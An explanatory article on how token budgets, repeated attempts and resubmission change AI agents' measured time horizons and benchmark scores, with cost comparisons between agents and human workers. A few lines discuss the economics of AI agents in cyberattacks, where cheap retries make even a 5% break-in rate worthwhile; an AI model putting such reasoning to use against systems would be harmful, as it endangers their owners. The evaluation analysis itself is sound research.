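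If all the tasks were equally long and β were 0.6, as Kwa and colleagues' horizons imply, the 13-point gain from 53% to 66% would make the horizon about 1.9 times as long. Benchmarks mix short and long tasks, which makes the average score less sensitive to the horizon, so 1.9 is probably too low. At AISI's exponent for cyber tasks, a tenfold budget makes the horizon about 4.5 times as long. Software horizons still seem to respond less to tokens than cyber horizons do. AISI noted in March that, judging by METR's results, continued gains at high budgets may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

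The figure of 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench's usual budget is based on the benchmark's longest time limit, but each task has its own limit, and the median is only 15 minutes. For at least half of the tasks, the usual budget is therefore much closer to the bottom of the range, around 1 million tokens. Someone who runs TerminalBench with its standard limits may be missing a good part of the 13 points, not only the last 1.3.

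*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about time limits on the same benchmark. With the default limit, OpenAI's models score much higher in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's scaffold. Most of the gap comes from the time limit, because Terminus-2 is slower. Agents also differ greatly in how much budget they need. GLM 5.1, for example, solves a large share of tasks on much smaller budgets than its rivals. A fixed limit therefore changes the ranking as well as the scores.

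Time made an even larger difference in *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write training data for other models. The model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 out of 1 with 45 minutes per attempt and 0.541 with 180 minutes. Its score on its weakest group of tasks rose from 0.06 to 0.44, and its strongest group at 45 minutes was no longer its strongest at 180. The comparison covers only one model and 24 tasks, with two attempts per task at each limit, so the exact ratio between the overall scores is uncertain, but scores improved on all three groups of tasks.

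### Why gains seem larger where agents can check their work

AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, as in coding, cybersecurity and mathematics, and less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. More tokens let an agent try more solutions, but this raises the success rate only if the agent can tell a good solution from a bad one, or at least notice that it hasn't finished.

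An agent can easily check its work on capture-the-flag tasks, because it either has the hidden string or doesn't. On FrontierMath, it can write a program to test a conjecture on small cases. On HealthBench, it responds to a medical conversation, and a separate model grades the response against criteria that doctors wrote. The agent can't run anything to find out whether its advice was complete.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) tests the role of feedback more directly by holding the number of tokens equal. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard coding tasks in several ways: by reasoning alone, by producing several answers and keeping the best, and by revising its code in response to feedback.

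| Budget | Reasoning alone | Best of several answers | Single agent revising on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| 5,000 tokens | 73.3% | 77.8% | 93.3% |

With 1,000 tokens, revising on feedback was the worst of the three strategies, presumably because few tokens were left for a second round. With 5,000 it was the best by far, and with 20,000 every strategy that used feedback solved at least 97.8% of the tasks, while the other two levelled off well below 100%. The experiment is small, with each task worth 6.7 percentage points, and dividing the budget differently raised reasoning alone to 86.7%. Even so, the results fit AISI's explanation, since feedback didn't help at the smallest budget but kept raising the score after the other methods had levelled off.

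Two of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks fit the explanation less well. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained 11.9 points even though they had no tools. Part of this came from feedback, since the gain was 15.5 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it didn't. But 8.3 points is still a lot for questions that an agent can check only by thinking again. Some of the questions may be easier to verify than to answer, as when the agent can substitute a solution back into an equation.

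On SWE-Bench Pro, agents gained only 0.3 points, even though they can run the code they are repairing. One reason is that the starting budget was already high, at 16 million tokens. Another is that agents stopped making use of the budget. Without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, and only 8% ran out of tokens, compared with 34% on TerminalBench. A likely explanation is that an agent's own tests can pass while the benchmark's tests fail, so the agent treats the task as finished.

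McFadyen and colleagues are cautious about HealthBench for similar reasons. The flat curve may mean that more tokens can't help because the models either have the medical knowledge or lack it. It may also mean that the grading model can't detect better answers, or that a scaffold built for iterative work is poorly suited to medical conversations.

Gains can also slow on tasks where agents can keep improving their work. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates solutions to open-ended tasks with Elo, the system that ranks chess players by their results against one another. Agents improved quickly at first and then more and more slowly, while in the records of human contestants, gains accelerated as they worked longer. If agents slow in the same way on the tasks used to measure time horizons, an exponent such as 0.65 would fall at larger budgets.

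### Runs of up to a billion tokens

*MirrorCode* gives agents very large budgets and an unusually good way to check their work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed the benchmark with METR. The agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. It can run the original and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. Its version has to produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests.

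The agent can score its code against the visible tests any number of times without ending the run. Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of the tests, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. In the original experiments, each attempt could use 1 billion tokens, except on the largest programs, which had a different budget. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days.

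In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, but they count as failures because the benchmark requires passing every test. Many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, which would have stopped the $251 run after at most 4% of its cost. The longest run in the experiments lasted 19 days, and the leaderboard's seven-day limit would have ended it just over a third of the way through.

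*Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the developers as saying that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, that another four had a run above 99%, and that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a 61,000-line configuration language from Apple. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives overall solve rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and reports that no model solved any of the tasks in the largest category. Both accounts can be right only if pkl is outside that category or if its rebuilt version, like gotree's, was slightly short of perfect.

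AISI cites MirrorCode as support for its own findings, because a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Extending AISI's cyber power law from 50 million to 1 billion tokens, another twentyfold increase, would give a horizon of about 98 hours, or two and a half working weeks. This is near the bottom of Epoch AI's estimate for gotree. The match is weak evidence, because the 98 hours is an 80% horizon on cyber tasks, while gotree is a single programming project whose human completion time is uncertain by a factor of eight.

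MirrorCode's tasks are also easier to check than most long projects, because the agent gets a working copy of the finished program and a tool that marks its work on demand. Few clients supply both. The programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild others that showed signs of it, but it doesn't rule out that memory helped. A commenter from METR on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post about the shortage of long tasks in METR's suite, wrote that MirrorCode had turned out to be less representative of the tasks in the suite. MirrorCode's results therefore can't simply be used to extend METR's chart to tasks of several weeks.

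## What do repeated attempts add?

A larger budget allows several attempts at a task instead of one longer run. If a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, four independent attempts would make the 50% time horizon about seven times as long. On METR's tasks the increase is probably closer to twofold, because an agent that fails a task once usually fails it again.

### Four ways to use several attempts

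Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice. The simplest way to use these attempts is to average them, which gives a success rate of 25%. METR does this for its time horizons. More attempts make the estimated success rate less noisy but don't lengthen the horizon. They also don't make the horizon much more certain, since METR's uncertainty comes mainly from which tasks the suite happens to contain.

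An evaluator can instead count the task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, a measure known as pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate from N attempts with C successes:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

In the example, there are 70 ways to pick four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is 55/70, or 79%. Putting the 25% average into 1 − (1 − p)⁴ would give 68%. This method underestimates pass@4 on average because errors in the estimate of p don't cancel out when 1 − p is raised to a power.

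A user who has to choose one of four answers, however, would succeed only 25% of the time by choosing at random, the same as with a single attempt. A user who could always recognise a correct answer would succeed 79% of the time, and any real method of choosing falls below that.

Finally, an agent can submit several answers within one run, keeping its files and its record of the task between submissions. It can then build on earlier work, but it also keeps any wrong assumption it made at the start.

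### The largest gain that independence would give

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds half the time when

1 − (1 − p)^k = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/k)

For k = 4, p is about 0.16, so the new 50% horizon is the task length at which a single attempt succeeds 16% of the time. The log-odds of success at that length are ln(0.16/0.84), or about −1.66, compared with 0 at the original horizon. With a slope β of 0.6, the new horizon is 1.66/0.6, or about 2.8, doublings longer, which makes it 6.8 times as long.

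A shallow slope makes this factor large. With β at 1.0, four independent attempts would lengthen the horizon only 3.2 times.

### Why real gains are smaller

If an agent always solves half of the two-hour tasks and never solves the other half, its success rate is 50%, the same as if it had an even chance on every task. But it would solve no more tasks with ten attempts at each than with one.

METR's data lie between this extreme and independence. Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption of independent runs "certainly wrong". Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data are unanimous: the model either always succeeds or always fails on the task. If runs were independent, about 60% would be expected to be unanimous.

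Zhao also gives a formula for how this agreement between runs affects the horizon. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty for the agent, which stays the same from run to run. Requiring all r runs to succeed then divides the horizon by r^θ, where θ is smaller the more the runs agree. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's result that requiring four successes out of four makes the 50% horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 about 2.4 times shorter, which corresponds to a θ of 0.63.

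To get from "all succeed" to "any succeeds", let P₁ be the success rate of one attempt and P₂, P₃ and P₄ the probabilities that two, three or four attempts all succeed. Then

P(any of four) = 4P₁ − 6P₂ + 4P₃ − P₄

At the agent's original 50% horizon, with β again at 0.6, these probabilities are 0.50, 0.41, 0.35 and 0.32. At least one attempt succeeds on about 66% of tasks, compared with 94% if attempts were independent. All four succeed on 32% of tasks, all four fail on 34%, and the rest have mixed results. METR describes the same rough split into thirds for GPT-5 near its horizon.

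Solving for the task length at which P(any of k) equals one half gives the last column below.

| Attempts allowed | Horizon gain if independent | Horizon gain with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8× | 1.5× |
| 4 | 6.8× | 2.0× |
| 10 | 21× | 2.6× |

The last column is a rough estimate. It uses an average θ across models. Zhao's median θ for the models with the longest horizons on Time Horizon 1.1 is lower, about 0.52, which would reduce the gain from four attempts to 1.8×. The estimate also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, which Zhao couldn't verify from METR's data.

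This estimate helps interpret the GPT-5.3 Codex result in the previous section, where rerunning failures with 10 million tokens made the cyber horizon 3.4 times as long. If repeated runs on those tasks have the same outcome as often as they do on METR's tasks, the second attempt would account for a factor of about 1.5 and the larger budget for a factor of about 2.3.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows a similar pattern on *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering. Astra attempted each of the benchmark's 29 game tasks three times. It solved 11 (38%) on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. If it had a 38% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 22 within three. It solved ten of the tasks on all three attempts.

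Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds can also hide differences between models. In *Bank-World* (2026), agents attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. In one setting, Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once and Sol solved 20, so their pass@8 scores were almost equal. But Sol solved eight tasks on all eight attempts, while Gemini solved none every time.

### Resubmitting within one run

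McFadyen and colleagues let agents keep submitting answers, with or without being told whether each was correct. The table shows how many percentage points the share of successful runs rose from the first submission to the best result over all submissions.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
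| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |

Feedback made by far the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no tools for checking their answers. An agent that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions because an agent could have tried each option until one was right. Even without those questions, agents needed 12 or 13 submissions to achieve 90% of their gain, mostly through many short attempts, compared with three submissions on FrontierMath and HealthBench.

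Feedback also significantly raised the share of runs that eventually succeeded on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. On TerminalBench, agents reached 90% of their gain within five submissions with feedback and within 14 without it. The feedback probably helped them decide when to change approach.

Even the gains without feedback depend on knowing the right answer, because the scorer counts each run's best submission. A user would normally receive only the last one. Scoring only the last submission doesn't change the results on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents that found a correct answer kept it. It lowers results most on HealthBench, where agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

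METR's horizons mostly exclude the gains from resubmission when the scaffold ends the run at the first submission. On TerminalBench, resubmission raised average success from about 55% to 66%. If all the tasks were equally long and β were 0.6, this increase would make the horizon about 1.7 times as long. The difference may shrink with newer models, which tended to gain less from resubmission on TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam because they solved more tasks on the first submission. That trend is tentative because it is based on only six models.

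### One long run or several short ones?

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them serially, on one long run, or in parallel, on several shorter ones. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats the number of attempts, k, and the maximum rounds of interaction per attempt, T, as separate budgets. Extra attempts don't help if each one is too short to complete the task. If a task requires at least forty commands, a thousand attempts of twenty commands each will all fail.

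McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their runs to compare one run that could use the whole budget with ten that could each use a tenth of it. They counted the task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The last column shows roughly where ten short runs began to do better than one long run.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
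| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

At the full budget, ten short runs do better than one long run on all five benchmarks. On the three where agents work with files and tools, they do better only near the full budget, because at smaller budgets each run has too few tokens to make much progress. Answering a question in Humanity's Last Exam takes far fewer tokens, so splitting the budget helps at smaller budgets too.

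The TerminalBench result is consistent with the horizon estimates. A tenfold token budget made the software horizon roughly 1.9 times as long, though that figure is probably too low, while ten attempts would make it about 2.6 times as long. On AISI's cyber tasks, spending more tokens in one run seems to help more than repeated attempts. With AISI's exponent of 0.65, four times the tokens in one run would make the horizon about 2.5 times as long, compared with 2.0 times for four attempts. This comparison is loose, since the exponent comes from 80% horizons on cyber tasks and the estimate for repeated attempts comes from 50% horizons on METR's tasks.

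The two largest gains depend on a language model that grades the answers, and it could mark a wrong answer correct on any of the ten attempts. This hardly matters on Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues checked the grader against two stronger models and found one false positive in 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, false positives could add at most about half a percentage point over ten attempts.

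The HealthBench grader was much noisier, and some of the 28-point gain probably comes from grading errors. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors average out because the grader overrates answers about as often as it underrates them. But pass@10 needs only one answer above the threshold, so errors that raise a score count for more than errors that lower one.

On every benchmark, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. The FrontierMath sample is small, but the overall trend suggests that newer models make better use of long runs. An evaluator who always split the budget would underestimate these models.

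A long run can also succeed less often than several short ones because invalid tool calls end it early. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a pair of attempts with 30 model calls each succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 5% for a single attempt with 60 calls. Most of the long runs ended because the agent produced three invalid tool calls in a row. When the experimenters started a new run only after such a breakdown, the success rate was also 9%. Restarting helped only because it used the calls left over when a run broke down. The experiment covered only four tasks, and the agent had previously failed each of them in five out of five attempts.

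### RE-Bench and research tasks

METR had already compared long and short attempts in *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024), which gave agents and human experts the same total time on each of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

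The best way to divide the 32 hours also differed, with human experts doing best in a few long attempts and agents in many short ones. The agents of 2024 made quick progress and then stalled, so starting over helped them more than spending another hour on the same attempt.

By early 2026, single attempts were enough for most of the RE-Bench problems in METR's horizon suite. METR lists four problems that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't always pass. It passed one problem half the time, two a quarter of the time, and never passed the fourth. Opus 4.6, released three months later, passed three of the four every time and the other 86% of the time. Removing the suite's public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, and METR attributes the difference almost entirely to RE-Bench.

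More recent work suggests that agents can now use attempts of a few hours, though not necessarily longer ones. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave agents a total of six hours on machine-learning problems and varied the time limit on each attempt. Single attempts improved as the limit rose, but the best result within the six hours stopped improving once the limit reached about three hours. Even when the prompt told agents to use up to 12 hours, they stopped much earlier on average.

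Extra attempts may also add little once an agent can reliably produce a decent solution. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents built predictive models. The experimenters selected the best valid model using one dataset, then scored it on another by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median AUC by 0.008, and the best of ten raised it by 0.014. The main benefit was protection against an unusually bad attempt.

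*Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research problems from 15 papers and found no meaningful link, within any one agent, between how long a run lasted and how well it scored. However, the agents chose when to stop and may have spent longer on harder problems, so this doesn't show whether making them continue would improve their scores.

### When nobody supplies the correct answer

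Success in any of k attempts is useful to someone who can recognise it. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) showed how large the gap can be between generating a correct answer and selecting it. As the number of samples grew, the share of problems with at least one correct answer eventually passed 95%, but the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most common one or the one a scoring model rated highest, stopped improving at around 100 samples. Majority voting, for example, misses a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples.

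Tests that the user or agent can run help, but only as far as they are accurate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the test passes every correct answer, and it also passes a fraction f of wrong ones. If the agent retries until an answer passes, the probability that this answer is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) f)

With p and f both at 10%, the limit is 53%, however many attempts the agent makes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same kind of limit with real unit tests, where the best number of attempts was often small.

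The right protocol therefore depends on who can check the work. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where a reliable check already exists, as with formal proofs or code that either runs or doesn't. Pass@k also suits cyberattacks in which a failed attempt doesn't harm the attacker, who needs only one working exploit and can see when it works. It is a poor guide to research or medical advice, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. A better protocol there scores the agent's final submission, or the one it picks from several attempts, without telling the agent which attempts are correct.

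Some users need the agent to succeed every time. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, uses a measure that requires all k attempts to succeed, because operators can't keep retrying until something works. By the estimates above, an agent with a two-hour horizon on single attempts would have a horizon of about four hours if one success in four attempts were enough, and 50 minutes if all four had to succeed. The two-hour figure is the relevant one for someone who delegates a task once and can't check the result.

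## How is the cost of an agent compared with a human wage?

In METR's 2025 data, a successful agent run usually cost less than a tenth of what a skilled person would have earned for the same task. That comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs and of the time people spend checking results. On a task that an agent completes half the time, failed runs and checking can easily cost more than the successful run.

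### METR's first comparison

Kwa and colleagues priced human work at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level (L4) engineer at Google divided by 2,000 working hours. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than 10% of the human's pay. For a two-hour task, that means less than $29 for the agent, compared with about $287 for the human. The models ran through Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial interfaces, so the agents' costs were presumably the list prices of their tokens.

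Kwa and colleagues concluded that evaluators could spend far more on each task before agents cost as much as people. For example, ten attempts at every task would make the 50% horizon about 2.6 times as long, by the previous section's estimate, if someone could recognise the successful attempt. Ord and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have since disagreed about whether agents' costs have risen relative to wages.

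The 10% figure covers only successful runs. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts at $20 each, that success took $200 of attempts, not $20. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work finding that failed runs also tend to cost more than successful ones.

The computing used by an agent's tools is a separate cost, but it was small on METR's original tasks. Kwa and colleagues used the equivalent of roughly 50,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors to run the models, including preliminary experiments. The agents' own experiments on the RE-Bench tasks took another 2,000 H100-hours, and the other tasks took 50,000 hours on ordinary processors. The tools' share would be much larger for a task that consists mostly of training models.

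The human wage is at least as uncertain as the agent's cost. Sun and colleagues value a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage across all occupations. A run that costs 10% of the Google engineer's pay costs 43% of the average worker's pay for the same hours.

The hours also depend on who would otherwise do the work. On one issue in METR's own code, a repository maintainer took 5 minutes and an outside contractor took 81. At METR's wage, that time costs $12 for the maintainer and $194 for the contractor, so an agent that fixed the issue for $5 would cost 42% or 3% as much as the human.

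The comparison also leaves out human failures. The human times for the HCAST tasks come from 286 successful attempts out of about 460, or 62%. This isn't a true success rate, because some of the other attempts were on tasks outside the suite or had other problems. If all the other attempts had been real failures and had taken as long as the successful ones, the human cost per success would be about 1.6 times the wage for a successful attempt.

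### Cost per attempt and cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure that includes failures, the expected cost per success. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs k and the success rate is p, then

cost per success = (a + k) / p

The cost ratio is the agent's inference cost divided by the human's pay for the same task. It depends heavily on what the agent's cost includes. Suppose a person paid $120 an hour takes two hours to do a task, which costs $240. Each attempt by an agent costs $20 and succeeds half the time, so a success takes two attempts on average. Someone paid the same wage as the first person takes 15 minutes to check each attempt, which costs $30.

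| What the agent's cost includes | Cost | Share of the human's $240 |
|---|---|---|
| The successful attempt | $20 | 8% |
| All attempts | $40 | 17% |
| All attempts and checking | $100 | 42% |

Under METR's 2025 comparison, this run would count as costing less than 10% of the human's pay. The agent is still cheaper when all costs are included, but $60 of the $100 pays for human time.

The $100 figure is based on the assumption that the agent will eventually succeed if it keeps trying. On METR's tasks, repeated runs usually have the same outcome, so the agent would keep failing many of the tasks it failed the first time. A more cautious manager might try the agent once and give the task to a person if it fails. The average cost is then $20 for the attempt, $30 for the check and half of $240 for the person, or $170 in total, which saves $70 a task instead of $140.

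Under either policy, trying the agent saves money only if its success rate exceeds (a + k) divided by the human's pay, which is 50/240, or 21%, in the example. Even if computing were free, the success rate would still have to exceed the checking time divided by the task time, which is 12.5% here.

Kwa and colleagues timed how long people took to check agents' work on METR's code. Maintainers needed 3.5 minutes per run on average, and contractors needed 8. At the maintainers' average, checking two attempts at the issue that a maintainer could fix in 5 minutes would take longer than fixing it. Easier issues were generally quicker to check, though, so the average probably overstates the checking time for that issue. Another issue took a maintainer nearly four hours, so a few minutes of checking would hardly matter.

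Businesses also pay for employee time, human review, retries and rework, all of which OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* counts in the full cost of a successful task. The scorecard also argues that the model with the lowest price per token isn't always the cheapest per result. OpenAI has an interest in arguing this because it sells expensive models, but research that Sun and colleagues cite supports the claim. Some models with low token prices cost more in practice because they generate more reasoning or take more steps.

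Irregular's measure can also make an agent look more useful than its success rate suggests. If an agent breaks into a system on 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $10, a success costs $200 on average, which may be cheap for an attacker who can try many targets without consequences.

### Do costs explode on long tasks?

An agent's cost per success could rise exponentially with the length of the task. The argument starts from a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its success rate halves with each additional h hours of task length:

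p(T) = 2^(−T/h)

Here T is the time a human takes to do the task and h is the half-life, which equals the 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

Let c be the agent's cost for an hour's worth of human work and w the human's hourly wage. One attempt costs cT, and a success takes 2^(T/h) attempts on average. The human costs wT, so T cancels out and

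cost ratio = (c/w) × 2^(T/h)

The agent and the human cost the same on tasks of length T = h × log₂(w/c), where h is the agent's half-life, w is the human's cost per hour of work and c is the agent's. If the agent is 32 times cheaper per hour, it breaks even on tasks of length 5h. Halving its price raises the break-even length only to 6h, while doubling its half-life doubles the break-even length. In this model, better reliability does much more than falling prices to make long tasks affordable.

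At the break-even point the agent succeeds only once in 32 attempts, so even a brief check of each attempt lowers that point considerably. If checking takes an eighth of the task time, as in the two-hour example, the break-even point falls from 5h to 2.7h. Even if computing were free, it would rise only to 3h.

In *Agent Economics*, Stakenborg (2026) applies the argument to an agent with a half-life of five hours. The agent takes 80 steps for each hour of human work at 22 cents a step, or $17.60 an hour, while the human costs $150 an hour. Her estimates also include the rising cost of rereading the record and some human oversight.

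| Task length | Expected attempts | Agent's cost | Human's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 | $43 | $150 | 0.28 |
| 8 hours | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 | 0.50 |
| 16 hours | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 | 1.37 |
| 40 hours | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 | 40.5 |
| 80 hours | 65,536 | $124 million | $12,000 | about 10,000 |

Stakenborg argues that agents with this half-life will remain useful mainly for tasks shorter than a day, and that this market is too small to justify current investment in AI infrastructure. She expects longer tasks to become affordable only if the half-life reaches 40 hours or more, which she thinks would require either very expensive scaling or models that learn while they work.

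She writes that doubling the half-life to ten hours would move the break-even point to around 40 to 60 hours, but her equation gives about 27. Her oversight charge is too small for tasks that need many attempts. It is capped at $90, which pays for 36 minutes of human time, or about eight seconds for each of the 256 attempts at a 40-hour task.

The five-hour half-life is also out of date. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. With Stakenborg's basic prices and no allowance for oversight or rereading, the break-even point would rise from about 15 hours to 37.

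### How fast does reliability fall?

Stakenborg revised her model the day after publishing it, following a comment from Ord. The revision allows the failure rate to fall as the agent gets further into a task:

p(T) = 2^(−(T/h)^κ)

The failure rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls over time when κ is below 1. In the second case, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data and estimated κ at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans. Ord has said that Hamilton is probably right that the rate falls.

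METR's published horizons also point to a κ below 1. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was a fifth as long, which corresponds to a κ of 0.7. The two horizons have grown at almost the same rate, with doubling times of 213 and 212 days, so the shape of the curve doesn't seem to have changed much as models improved.

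At a κ of 0.7, the break-even point for Stakenborg's basic prices moves from about 15 hours to 25. On an 80-hour task, an agent costs about 15 times as much as a human instead of 7,700 times, and a threefold increase in the half-life would be enough to make it competitive.

METR's logistic curve has an even milder effect on costs. With a slope β of 0.6, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, so the expected number of attempts is 1 + 1.8^d, where d is the number of doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The table below compares the three curves for an agent that is 32 times cheaper per hour than a human, with no checking.

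| Task length | Constant failure rate | Falling rate, κ = 0.7 | METR's logistic curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2h | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 4h | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 8h | 8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 16h | 2,048 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Break-even length | 5h | 10h | 53h |

The "exponential wall" therefore depends on how often agents succeed at tasks many times longer than their horizons. The predicted success rates at 8 hours are 0.4%, 5% and 14%. Telling these predictions apart takes many attempts at long tasks, and the result depends on which long tasks the suite contains. A few long tasks that are easy for agents could raise the average success rate without making the others cheaper.

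This variation between tasks also limits what can be concluded from the cost ratios. If an agent always fails on six of every seven 8-hour tasks, a company that needs one of those six done can't get it done by paying for more attempts, however low the average cost per success.

The models also assume that each failed attempt costs as much as a complete one. With a half-life of one hour, a five-hour task takes 32 attempts, or 160 hours' worth of agent work. If each attempt stopped as soon as the agent made its fatal mistake, the total would be about 45 hours. If the task could be split into five one-hour parts with a reliable test after each, the total would be about ten hours. This is one reason agents are most economical in programming, where automatic tests can catch mistakes early.

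Stakenborg is less optimistic about splitting tasks. She estimates that dividing a 24-hour task into four to eight parts reduces the agent's cost from 4.3 times the human's to between one and two times. But in her table, six separate four-hour tasks cost about $1,170, a third of the human's $3,600, and she adds only about $15 for each handoff. Her higher estimate would make sense only if the agent lost a lot of useful information between parts. Some long tasks, such as designing the structure of a large program, may be impossible to divide into separate parts.

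Failed work can also have value. A person may be able to finish an agent's incomplete program faster than they could write a new one, and a formula based only on whether the agent succeeds leaves out the time saved.

### When does a small budget cost more?

A tight token budget lowers the cost of each attempt but can raise the cost per success. An agent that runs out of tokens just before finishing costs almost as much as one that succeeds but produces nothing the evaluator will count. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) describes the same trade-off for agents that run on a company's own hardware. A larger budget raises the success rate but also lets each failed run use more energy.

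AISI and Irregular found that, on their difficult cyber tasks, cost per success first fell as the budget rose, because more runs had enough tokens to succeed. At still higher budgets, cost per success rose, because the extra tokens went mostly to runs in which the agent had already made a fatal error or couldn't solve the task.

AISI's earlier example shows where the cost per success might be lowest. In that example, each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If every run used its whole budget, the cost per success would be as follows.

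| Budget per run | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 1% | 117 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 18% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

Successful runs stop early, so the true figures at large budgets would be lower. AISI suggests that evaluators could avoid overspending by using the budget at the lowest point of the curve. In this example, though, that point is at about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds on only 8% of attempts, so an evaluator who chose it would greatly underestimate what the model can do.

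Checking makes larger budgets more economical, because a user has to check every attempt, long or short. If a check costs as much as 20 million tokens, the most economical budget in the example rises to about 13 million tokens, where the success rate is about 20%. A company whose staff check the results should therefore give its agents more tokens per attempt than an attacker who can see immediately whether an attack has worked.

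### Prices, caching and effort

Most cost comparisons use list prices, which are what customers pay rather than what the provider spends. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped reduce its serving costs by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. If OpenAI kept its prices the same, its own cost of using agents would fall while its customers' cost ratios stayed the same.

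A company that runs a model on its own hardware pays for the device, the electricity and any software licence the agent occupies, rather than for each token. Li and colleagues point out that a local run can fail after forty minutes without its cost appearing on any bill. The company may then conclude that failures are free, even though they used electricity and delayed other work.

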